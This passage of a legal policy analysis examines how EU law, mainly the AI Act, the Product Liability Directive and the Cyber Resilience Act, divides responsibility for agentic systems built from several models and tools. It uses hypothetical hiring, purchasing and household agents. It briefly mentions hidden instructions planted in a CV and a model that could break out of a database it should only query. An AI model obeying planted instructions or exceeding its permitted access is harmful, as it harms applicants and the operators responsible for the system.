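In the hiring example, the large model's provider knows how it trained and tested the model but doesn't know the integrator's instructions or the employer's records. The integrator knows the agent's design but very little about how either model was trained. The employer sees whom the agent rejects but may not see why. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when its model runs inside a particular agent with particular tools. Much of the work of managing these risks therefore falls to system providers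 and deployers, which generally have less technical expertise. The Act assumes that they can do this work with the information model providers disclose. Gardhouse and colleagues think they also need the technical means to monitor the agent and override its actions.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a legal regime can cope with roles split among many companies as long as someone is liable in the end. They worry more that it takes longer to establish who caused what, because nobody can cleanly separate a general-purpose model from the changes a company has made to it or the application built around it. For the hiring agent, the Act makes the integrator responsible, so the many-hands argument only casts doubt on whether the integrator can fulfill its duties.

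The argument is stronger where agents from different organisations interact. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Mila research institute in Quebec, concentrates on these cases. Suppose the purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent that raises its price when stock runs low. The purchasing agent treats a rising price as a sign of shortage and orders more. Each agent may have passed all its provider's tests, yet together they drive up both the price and the size of the order. Neither agent is high-risk. Nugteren warns that agents like these can create collective risks that no individual provider is obliged to assess.

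Nugteren points out that the single-system rule in the Commission's draft would not help, because it covers only configurations that jointly serve one high-risk purpose. The two trading agents serve different companies, and neither has a high-risk purpose.

Nugteren doesn't want the AI Act to cover every risk of this kind. Cartel-like collusion between agents may belong under competition law, and other risks under the rules for energy, health care or finance. Another law may therefore make someone responsible for a risk that nobody has to assess under the AI Act.

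### The supplier of a tool

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the tool supplier perhaps the hardest case. An agent's tools largely determine what it can do. Yet many tool suppliers, such as the supplier of the database connector, are neither model providers nor system providers and have no duty of their own to assess how agents use their tools.

The Act applies to such suppliers only through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider of a high-risk system and those who supply its tools, services, components or models. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the agreement to specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Article 25(4) exempts anyone who makes a tool publicly available under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages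 such developers to publish documentation in widely used forms, such as model cards and data sheets.

The same kind of tool can therefore have a different legal position depending on its licence and on the agent that uses it.

| What the agent uses | Article 25(4) | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paid database connector, in the hiring agent | Written agreement required | The Act leaves the details to the two companies |
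| Open-source connector, in the hiring agent | Exempt | The integrator has no right to help from the developer |
| Smaller open-weight model, in the hiring agent | Written agreement required | The developer may not know who downloaded the model |
| Web search that the hiring agent calls while running | Covered by the wording, unless the service is open-source | The supplier may not know the agent exists |
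| Paid database connector, in the purchasing agent | Does not apply | The buyer gets only what it negotiates |

The third row arises because the open-licence exemption in Article 25(4) excludes general-purpose models. The supplier of such a model must still comply with Article 25(4), even where an open licence releases it from the duty in Article 53 to document the model for downstream providers. A developer who has put a model online for anyone to download will rarely have a written agreement with each company that uses it.

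Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, examines the case of an agent that uses a web search service. The agent connects to the service only while it is running, so a written agreement "appears infeasible". Such services are often free of charge, but that doesn't make them open-source, so the open-source exemption doesn't normally apply. On a literal reading, a search company could owe assistance to integrators it doesn't know about.

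Schnurr would avoid this result by reading the paragraph narrowly. A supplier would have duties only if it had a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system. It could also avoid those duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, unless its conduct showed that it knew of and accepted such a use. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, duties designed for high-risk AI would spread to ordinary digital services. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents.

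The practical argument is convincing, but the wording of the Act weighs against it. When someone turns another company's system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) lets the original provider opt out of helping. Article 25(4) has no such clause, as Schnurr acknowledges, and the legislature didn't add one when it amended both paragraphs in 2026. In Schnurr's favour, recital 88 refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which hardly describes a website an agent happens to consult.

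On either reading, the integrator stays responsible for the hiring agent. It chose the connector and can test, restrict or replace it. If the Act does not cover a tool supplier, a risk is left with no responsible party only if the agent's provider also has no duty to assess that risk, as with the purchasing agent.

### Systems that change after approval

In October 2025, the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, published *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*. In this brief, Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) say that the AI Act only partially addresses the risks of systems that can evolve unpredictably, interact with other agents and operate beyond meaningful human control. They call for a shift from "static, product-focused regulation" to continuous oversight. Their proposals include amendments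 and additions to the AI Act, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025).

Their main concern is change over time, whereas Nugteren's is the boundary between organisations. One of them, Jun Pang, explains in the University of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026) that current rules assume people can understand and manage a system's behaviour once it has been approved. But an agent may behave in ways that nobody anticipated when it was approved.

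This criticism is too harsh as a description of the high-risk rules. Risk management under Article 9 continues throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. The criticism is fairer for systems outside the high-risk class, which have no such monitoring duty. The brief also covers a much wider range of harms than the Act's product rules, including job losses, market concentration and emotional dependence on AI companions. Better supervision of individual agents would do little about mass unemployment, so the brief is only partly an argument about missing duties.

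### Providers and deployers

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) criticize the Act's separation between provider and deployer. In their example, a deployer takes an open-weight model, adds a program loop that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. They say that the separation then "collapses", and that the Act provides no clear framework for attributing liability for what the resulting system does.

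The Act is clearer about this example than they suggest. The company has built an AI system for its own use, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer.

Their objection is more persuasive when the deployer starts from a finished system. Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. Connecting the office assistant to a payment interface is none of these. The company remains the deployer of a system that isn't high-risk, and the assistant's provider may never learn of the connection.

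Osmond and Jego also argue that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable for its developer, because the agent generates them as it goes. But Article 9 covers foreseeable risks, and a risk can be foreseeable even when the exact steps are not. Although the integrator can't predict each query the hiring agent will send, it can predict that an agent with permission to change records will sometimes change the wrong one.

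### Missing duties and impossible duties

Critics of the Act often use the word "gap" both for a risk that nobody has to assess and for one that somebody has to assess but can't. The two trading agents are an example of the first. For the second, where the duty is impossible or at least very difficult to meet, suppose the hiring agent emails former employers for references and their AI office assistants write the replies. The integrator can foresee that AI will write some of the replies, but it cannot test its agent against every assistant on the market.

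Defenders have a good reply, at least on who is responsible. Article 9 includes a duty on misuse involving other AI systems, and Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. "Other systems" is broad enough to include an ordinary database connector. If a garbled reply from a former employer's assistant lowers an applicant's score, the integrator can't excuse itself by saying the error came from outside.

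The integrator can do something useful without testing every possible partner. It can test the agent with false, contradictory and manipulative references, limit how far any reference may change a score, and pass odd replies to a recruiter. Nugteren likewise asks providers to test kinds of interaction, such as conflicting instructions or dealings with systems that pursue other goals, and observes that providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as it becomes routine for agents from different companies to work together.

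*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The law still makes the provider responsible for this risk, since it may not sell a system that fails the requirements. But in practice most providers assess their own conformity, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires an external assessment only in limited circumstances. A provider may therefore sincerely declare that the remaining risk is acceptable without having a sound way to measure it.

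The Act itself can put a company in this position. Suppose an employer uses the office assistant to screen applicants and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must normally give the new one technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A seller of office assistants has good reason to specify this, since the same exclusion helps keep its own product out of the high-risk class. The employer then has all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs from the seller. The employer could have avoided this by respecting the exclusion, but applicants have no control over whether it does.

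The reply based on Articles 9 and 15(4) has two further limits. Those articles don't apply to agents outside the high-risk class, and Article 15(4) concerns how well a system withstands faults, not the problems it causes elsewhere. A hiring agent could overload a small firm's server with reference requests and still be robust itself. Article 9 would cover the damage only if it threatened health, safety or fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) adds that the Act interprets robustness narrowly, emphasizing technical redundancy. Redundancy, such as a backup server, does little to help when an agent's objectives gradually shift.

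Some patterns are also invisible to any single high-risk provider. Suppose twenty employers use hiring agents from different companies, all built on the same large model, and the model marks down an unusual but valid qualification. Each provider may find a small and acceptable effect in its own tests, yet all twenty employers reject an applicant who has that qualification. Article 72(2) requires each provider to analyse its system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but these agents never interact, and Nugteren knows of no mechanism for providers to share such findings. The model provider sees the whole market, but it would have to assess the effect only if the effect counted as a systemic risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati also find it unclear whether model providers bear any responsibility for the results when agents do interact.

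### Proposed remedies

Gardhouse and colleagues would begin by pooling important information that companies already supply under the Act, at the AI Office or another central body. That could reveal the pattern among the twenty employers, if the providers' reports were detailed enough to compare. It would help less with the trading agents, because the pool would contain the least information about systems that nobody has to assess. The agents' providers have no conformity documents to file and no high-risk system to register.

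Several proposals would help companies that already have duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the delayed technical standards to cover agents explicitly, and they want the AI Office to issue guidance on risks that arise only between agents. Nugteren would have providers document how their agents behave when they compete and cooperate, and state plainly where they have not tested them with other agents. Agents would also carry verifiable identifiers, and providers would keep logs that let investigators reconstruct an exchange. Faroldi asks the AI Office to commission an independent study of whether Article 9 can work for agents already on the market. Such a study would be worth having before the high-risk duties begin, given how far the critics disagree on that point.

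None of these measures would oblige anyone to assess the purchasing agent. To create that duty, Nugteren suggests adding agents to the high-risk list once they pass a threshold of autonomy or capability. The threshold would reflect how independently an agent acts and how sensitive its tools are, so an agent with access to financial systems would rank above one that only searches the web. This would answer the artefact argument, because connecting the office assistant to a payment interface could then change its legal class.

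Nugteren proposes that the Commission do this by delegated act under Article 7, but that power doesn't cover purchasing. A threshold that applied regardless of the agent's purpose would therefore need new legislation, as the ACM committee recommends. The legislature would also have to decide who must act when a deployer adds a tool that takes an agent over the threshold, since the original provider may not know about the addition.

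## The case for leaving the rest to contracts, product law and liability

Covering every capable agent, whatever its purpose, would take new legislation, which a third group doubts the EU needs. It argues that the AI Act doesn't have to assign every risk in advance, because companies must pay for harm their products cause, other laws govern security and personal data, and companies can divide the remaining risks by contract. In its view, further duties would mostly add costs and overlap with existing law.

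### Who makes the argument

Trade associations have made this case most plainly, though chiefly against the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. DIGITALEUROPE argued in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) that "the easiest burden to remove is one yet to be put in place." Twelve associations, including the Business Software Alliance and MedTech Europe, signed *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They argued that the EU had only just extended product liability to software and should try that out before adding anything. They added that companies faced several other new digital laws whose overlaps nobody had yet assessed, and that a new liability law could disrupt "well-established contractual liability practices", which let businesses divide responsibility along a supply chain to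 suit their needs.

The law firm Steptoe applies similar reasoning to agents, which it describes as "already subject to extensive regulation under EU law". It concedes that when an agent causes harm, responsibility may be hard to divide among the model developer, system provider, deployer and user. Among academics, Schnurr comes closest to this view, arguing that duties designed for high-risk AI should not spread to ordinary digital services.

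The trade associations were not writing about agents. Whether their argument works for combined systems depends on how each of the other laws applies when several components fail together.

### Product liability for a combined system

The argument rests mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The recitals of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) treat software as a product even when customers only use it online, and treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

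Suppose a family buys a household agent that manages its calendar and heating. One model reads the calendar, a second plans the heating, and a connector passes the plan to the radiators. In January the first model correctly records that the family will be away for two weeks. The second therefore plans no heating for that period. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the floor. The agent is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act, so no company had to assess beforehand what its two models might do together.

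The Directive nevertheless gives the family a good claim. Article 8 makes the agent's provider liable for the whole product, including any defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. The family can also sue the maker of such a component, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, it can recover the full amount from any of them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable, and no contract can limit the family's rights under the Directive.

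The provider can't easily avoid liability by saying that the failure was unexpected. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. It has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The provider would struggle to prove this here, because a simulated winter holiday would have revealed the problem. The defence also varies by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

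The third view therefore works well for the household agent. The AI Act required no assessment of the combination, but one company must pay if it goes wrong, so that company has a reason to test it.

The Directive will not start to apply everywhere in the Union at once, because it takes effect between private parties through national law. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only three member states that had written it into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more that had drafts. On 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had still not published a draft.

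### Proving which component failed

One objection to relying on liability is that nobody may be able to show which of several components caused the harm. Writing from Malta, Micallef Grimaud (2026) says in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that, in a claim under national law, proving a malfunction and who should answer for it requires complex, case-by-case analysis.

The Directive avoids much of this by letting the claimant treat the product as a whole. The family has to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but not which model was at fault. The provider can settle that question later with its suppliers, at its own expense.

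The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim against the provider. Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, without explaining how the models work. The provider may rebut each of these presumptions.

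These rules help less when the user combines the products. Suppose the family had bought the agent from one company and the radiator controls from another, and connected them itself. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it, so the agent's provider would not automatically be liable for a fault in the controls. A court would judge each product separately, taking into account the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The family might have to bring a separate claim against each company, with each blaming the other.

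Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, think the problem is worst where agents from different organisations act together. Courts answer such questions slowly and after the event, if at all, and may struggle to trace the evidence to a responsible person. Blycha and colleagues use this to argue for a registration system they designed, but one can accept their account of the problem without accepting that system. In the earlier example of a purchasing agent and a sales agent that drive up a price between them, a court might find neither product defective.

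The presumptions also depend partly on the regulation this view would limit. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Under the recitals, this includes products that lack legally required logging functions. A claimant injured by a high-risk system can therefore point to the AI Act's requirements on logs or accuracy, but the family can't, because those requirements don't apply to its household agent. The agent may also have kept no useful record of what its models exchanged.

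### Losses that product liability leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

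This excludes the main harms from most of the combined systems discussed so far.

| Harm | Under the Product Liability Directive | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| The household agent lets the pipes freeze | Covered | Contract with the seller |
| The household agent deletes family photographs | Covered, but no material loss if the family can restore them free of charge | Contract with the seller |
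| The hiring agent marks down mothers | Not covered | Discrimination law; data protection law |
| The purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice | Not covered | Contract with the provider |
| Two trading agents drive up a price | Not covered | Contract; possibly competition law |

Specialists can overlook the Directive's limits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* illustrates strict liability with a financial agent that recommends selling on the basis of outdated data and loses its client a large sum. That client would probably recover nothing under the Directive, because the loss is purely financial (recital 24).

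Supporters can reply that the Directive leaves every other claim intact. A rejected applicant may still sue the employer under discrimination law, and a company that pays a fraudulent invoice may have a claim under its contract with the agent's provider. But the Directive doesn't help claimants with evidence in those cases. In the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), civil society organisations objected that people cannot realistically prove that a particular AI system caused the discrimination they suffered. They also pointed out that the Directive gives no claim against the deployer, such as a bank or insurer that uses someone else's system, although that is whom an affected person would naturally approach.

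The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have filled part of this gap. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), it would have compelled the disclosure of technical documentation and eased the burden of proof in claims against both providers and users of AI. In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, giving the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* adds that the Commission reserved the right to propose something else, and that the directive's supporters in Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry. In July 2025 a study commissioned by the European Parliament concluded that neither this directive nor the Product Liability Directive dealt adequately with AI, and recommended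 a separate strict liability law for high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

The industry coalition claimed that the Parliament's research service had confirmed the "absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". But by the coalition's own account, the service found that the Commission's impact assessment didn't clearly explain how the two directives would fit together. That fault in the assessment doesn't show that there was no gap.

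The withdrawal is awkward for the third view, whose supporters prefer liability after the event to duties in advance, because many of them opposed the law that would have strengthened liability. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* notes, on cost, that such a law imposes no requirements on how companies design or produce a system. Companies would probably need insurance, but by the Commission's figures 85% of products and services on the internal market are already insured. The associations could answer that uncertain liability also discourages investment, and that harm to applicants is better left to discrimination law. That position is coherent, but it means accepting that some people with good claims will fail to prove them.

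Compensation also comes too late for some harms. An applicant who misses a job because of a faulty ranking may never find out. Supporters reasonably argue that the prospect of paying makes companies more careful, and that insurers will demand precautions before covering an agent. But the evidence on insurance isn't encouraging so far. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that traditional insurers are withdrawing cover through broad exclusions for AI, while specialists cover only narrow risks.

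### Security and personal data

Other laws do impose duties in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts agents into nine common kinds, such as recruitment, accounting and customer service, and maps the laws that each may trigger. At least ten EU instruments besides the AI Act can apply. Whether they apply depends on an agent's external actions, such as which data it handles and where it publishes, not on how its models fit together.

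For combined systems, the most useful of these is probably the Cyber Resilience Act. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that people can foreseeably connect to a device or network. A database connector sold as installable software fits this description. Its supplier must build it securely, deal with vulnerabilities, and report within 24 hours any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and the remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

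This answers critics who say that tool suppliers have no duties of their own, but it covers security, not safety in general. The household agent can be secure and still cause the pipes to freeze. Software that customers only use online may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which could exclude the web search service that the hiring agent consults. The general standards being written for that Act don't deal with hidden instructions like those an applicant might put in a CV. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard is meant to do that, but it concerns high-risk systems.

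Data protection law applies to nearly every agent, whatever its risk class, because almost all agents handle personal data. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority published guidance confirming that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible for the personal data the agent processes, however independently the agent acts. The Dutch authority took the same position on responsibility that month.

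The Spanish authority also adopted the rule of thumb that an agent should not do three things at once without human oversight: read untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and take actions that affect people. The hiring agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, opens applicants' records and writes scores. The office assistant might too, once its owner connects it to a payment interface. Its class under the AI Act would stay the same, but it would need closer supervision under the Spanish rule.

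This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because an existing law covers a risk that the AI Act's classification misses. But the guidance comes from one national authority, and it concerns personal data, so it is little help to a company whose purchasing agent repeatedly orders the wrong steel.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* only partly supports this view. It finds that existing law addresses many of the risks of agents in principle, and that the Cyber Resilience Act applies to agents outside the high-risk class. But it also finds that when an agent is neither high-risk nor built into a physical product, no EU law requires its maker to ensure, before sale, that normal operation won't harm people. General product safety law probably doesn't cover standalone software. The paper also finds no adequate rules for agents that discover and connect to new tools while running.

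### Contracts between unequal companies

Contracts can be more detailed than any statute. The integrator behind the hiring agent could ask the large model's provider to announce changes in advance, help investigate failures, and pay a share of any damages. Matheson suggests settling who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance, and who decides when to act on a problem. These are sensible questions for any product with several suppliers, but the answers will vary too much for a legislature to write them all down.

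Whether the integrator gets such terms depends on its bargaining power. A company with ten employees that buys access to a leading model will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. The trade associations praise the flexibility of contracts, but their statements contain no evidence on how often small buyers can negotiate.

The Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover damages from a micro or small enterprise that made a software component of its product. It gives no matching protection to a small manufacturer that buys from a large supplier. Article 15 stops companies from limiting their liability towards injured people, but it doesn't govern how companies divide the compensation among themselves. A small integrator might therefore have to compensate a victim in full and then recover little from the model provider because of the provider's terms.

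Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that, whatever the contract says, a victim can sue the model provider directly if the model was a defective component. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. That defence fits the household agent, since each model worked properly and only the combination failed. The smaller company, which designed the combination, would have to pay. This is fair if it could have found the problem by testing, but less fair if it needed information that the model provider wouldn't share.

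In some cases the AI Act makes up for weak bargaining power by requiring documentation from model providers and written agreements for high-risk systems. Supporters of the third view can welcome these requirements, even though they are regulatory duties. Small integrators may also be able to switch to a competing model or run an open-weight one, which limits a large provider's leverage over them.

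### The cost of further duties

The remaining argument is that new duties would cost more than they are worth. The EU's institutions accepted part of this argument when they wrote the Digital Omnibus. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission estimated possible savings of €297.2 to €433.2 million. The final law also reduced overlap. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online commentary, the law's recitals give possible overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery regulation as the reason for leaving machinery mainly to its own sector's rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also amended the aviation safety rules.

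The laws do overlap. A single leak through an agent's connection to a database can require one report under cybersecurity law within 24 hours and another under data protection law within 72, each to a different authority. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also finds that separate committees are writing the cybersecurity standards for the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, with no published guide to how the two sets of requirements relate. A small company may well spend money working this out that it could have spent on testing.

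But the Omnibus supports this case less than it seems to. The Commission's estimated savings come from making existing duties cheaper to meet, and its proposal stated that the amendments did not affect the substantive requirements for AI systems. It prepared no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The estimate therefore does not show what it would cost to require someone to assess the purchasing agent. Parliament and Council also rejected the Commission's proposal to reduce the burden by dropping the registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class.

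The argument from overlap is strongest for products that several laws already cover, such as the hiring agent, which falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules, data protection law and discrimination law. The argument is much weaker for the purchasing agent. In the map of overlapping duties, an agent that processes invoices triggers little more than data protection law, so a new duty to assess it would hardly duplicate anything.

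For that agent, supporters have a stronger case if they argue that a duty is unnecessary. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the company using it bears most of the loss. The company can test the agent, cap its spending or buy a different one, and the law normally lets businesses take such risks with their own money. This argument works as long as those who bear the loss had a say in the arrangement. It doesn't cover the customers of two companies whose trading agents push up prices, or the applicant whose CV two models together misread, because they had no say.

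## Whether downstream providers get the information they need

If an agent's two models together misread an applicant's CV, the applicant depends on the integrator to have noticed the fault before selling the agent. The integrator can find some faults by testing, but for others it needs facts that only its suppliers have, such as what data a model was trained on and when it tends to fail. Article 53 already requires model providers to document their models, but the written agreements under Article 25 become compulsory for recruitment only in December 2027.

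Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, considers this arrangement broadly sufficient because standardised documentation gives integrators what they need for their own risk management, and they can ask the model provider for more where gaps remain. Whether the arrangement is sufficient depends first on what the documentation must contain.

### The minimum list in Annex XII

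The European Commission's *Annex XII* has eleven items. Eight form a general description of the model: its intended tasks and the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the release date and distribution methods, its interaction with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, the architecture and number of parameters, the format of inputs and outputs, and the licence. The other three are the technical means an integrator needs (such as instructions and tools), the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of the training, testing and validation data.

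An engineer could connect the large model to the hiring agent with this information, but the integrator needs more to meet its legal duties. The table compares the list with five of the requirements for high-risk systems, as they stand in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

| Integrator's duty | Relevant items in Annex XII | What the integrator needs but the list omits |
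|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Intended tasks; acceptable uses; interaction with outside software | Known risks and failure modes, and what the provider did about them |
| Data (Art. 10) | Type, origin and curation of the data | Gaps in the data; results of bias checks |
| Instructions (Art. 13) | Format and size of inputs | Accuracy, its variation between groups of people, and conditions that reduce it |
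| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Intended tasks | Limitations; signs of malfunction; help in interpreting output |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Architecture; software versions; interaction with outside software | Test results; known vulnerabilities; changes in behaviour after an update |

The licence, release date and distribution methods matter for the contract but have little to do with any of these duties. The list's item on outside software comes closest to covering combined systems. It should cover how the large model calls the database connector, but does not have to cover what the model does when the connector returns the wrong applicant's record.

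The item on data is also less useful than it looks. The integrator might learn that the training data consisted of filtered web pages and licensed books. Where Article 10 applies in full, it requires an examination for possible bias and for gaps in view of the intended purpose. A description of sources doesn't show whether the training data included enough CVs with foreign degrees for the model to process them properly.

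Annex XII doesn't list the findings of a systemic-risk assessment either. If the large model's provider discovered that the model could break out of a database it should only query, the annex would not oblige the provider to warn the integrator. It also doesn't require notice of changed behaviour. If an update made the model penalise employment gaps more heavily, the accuracy figures in the integrator's instructions would be out of date, and the integrator might first learn of the change from a rejected applicant.

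Teichmann likens the documentation that Annex XII requires to a model card, a standard description of a model that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card covers known risks, failure modes and performance across groups of people. Annex XII lists none of these, so Teichmann's confidence in the documentation would be better justified if it had to contain what a model card does. Teichmann also says Article 53 requires providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but that phrase does not appear in the article.

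Some of what an integrator needs can't come from a document. Under Article 13, deployers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, and under Article 14 so must the people who oversee it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a developer that has to explain each prediction but can't probe a supplier's model as it could its own. The developer must build its explanation on the suppliers' explanations, and the result can become steadily less reliable. In the hiring agent, an explanation of a rejection would rest on the large model's account of its ranking, which depends on what the smaller model extracted from the CV. Annex XII doesn't give the integrator the technical access to check either step.

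### The wider duty and its limits

Annex XII sets only the minimum content of the documentation, which Article 53(1)(b) also requires to enable system providers to understand the model and comply with the Act. A model provider that supplies only the eleven items in the annex may therefore still break the law. The integrator has to declare its agent's accuracy and warn employers of foreseeable risks, and it would struggle to do that well without knowing how the model performed in tests.

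A model provider could argue in reply that the legislature decided who should see test results and left integrators out. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 53(1)(a) expressly includes the model's evaluation results in a separate file for the authorities, but the provision on downstream documentation does not expressly include them.

The wider reading is more convincing, because the words about understanding and compliance would add nothing if providers only had to supply the items on the list. But even on that reading, the duty probably covers only what the provider knows about its own model. Article 53 is unlikely to require a provider to run a new test on employment gaps just because one of its customers sells recruitment software.

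The provider must keep an up-to-date file for the authorities, containing at least the information in Annex XI, and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. For systemic-risk models, a second part of Annex XI adds a detailed account of the evaluations and any adversarial testing. The authorities may ask for this information to assess a high-risk system that another company built on the model. An authority examining the hiring agent could therefore read test results that the integrator has never seen, and then fault the integrator for a weakness they reveal. This would be fair if the integrator could have found the weakness through its own tests, but not if finding it required access to the model's training.

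Trade secrets also limit the information system providers receive. The duty to inform them applies "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and the Act doesn't specify how to weigh that protection against a system provider's need to comply. Under Article 53(7), anyone who obtains information under the article must keep it confidential, which weakens the case for refusing to share any. A model provider with thousands of customers may still doubt that all of them will keep its secrets, particularly if some are competitors. Schnurr adds that attackers could exploit details of a model's vulnerabilities, and that performance figures can be commercially sensitive.

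The Code of Practice makes the duty more precise for companies that have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a reproduction of that part of the Code, signatories commit to drawing up the documentation and keeping it current, providing it to those entitled to it, and controlling its quality and security. They may use a model documentation form, which indicates whether each item is meant for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories also publish a contact address for requests.

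Signatories also promise to provide additional information on request if a downstream provider needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. They must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This gives the integrator a practical way to get the evaluation results and failure modes that Annex XII omits, but it has to know what to ask for. Signatories update the documentation when a model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years, but the chapter doesn't commit them to telling each customer about the changes.

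### Open models

The exemption for open models in Article 53(2) frees the smaller model's developer from preparing both sets of documents, although it must still cooperate with the authorities. Teichmann explains the exemption on the grounds that a developer can no longer control what others do with its model's parameters once it has released them. That is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every later use, but a weaker one for excusing it from writing down what it knows about the model. Teichmann also notes, citing the legal scholar Hacker, that it remains unclear how open a model must be to qualify.

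Openness partly compensates the integrator, which can run the smaller model on its own machines, keep the same version for years and test it as often as it likes. The integrator has much less freedom with a model that runs on the provider's servers and may be changed by the provider.

The exemption excludes systemic-risk models, so the large model's provider would have to prepare both sets of documentation even if that model were open too. Whether an open model is exempt depends on its capabilities, not on what people use it for. A modest open model that helps to rank job applicants may therefore come with no documentation, even though a frontier open model in a recipe app comes with it.

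### Article 25 before and after the amendment

The Omnibus rewrote two paragraphs of Article 25. The European Commission's summary of its November 2025 proposal lists no change to this article, so Parliament and Council appear to have added the new wording.

| Provision | Wording of 2024 | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2: what the initial system provider owes | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | The same, expressly including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing |
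| Paragraph 2: if that provider clearly ruled out high-risk use | No duty to hand over the documentation | No duty to cooperate or to hand over the documentation |
| Paragraph 4: supplies that require a written agreement | AI systems, tools, services, components and processes | The same, plus AI models |
| Paragraph 4: exemption for free and open-source supplies | Tools, services, processes and components, except general-purpose models | Unchanged |

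Paragraph 2 binds a company that sold an AI system, but only after someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk version of it. It doesn't bind the provider of the model inside that system. Paragraph 4 binds both the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier.

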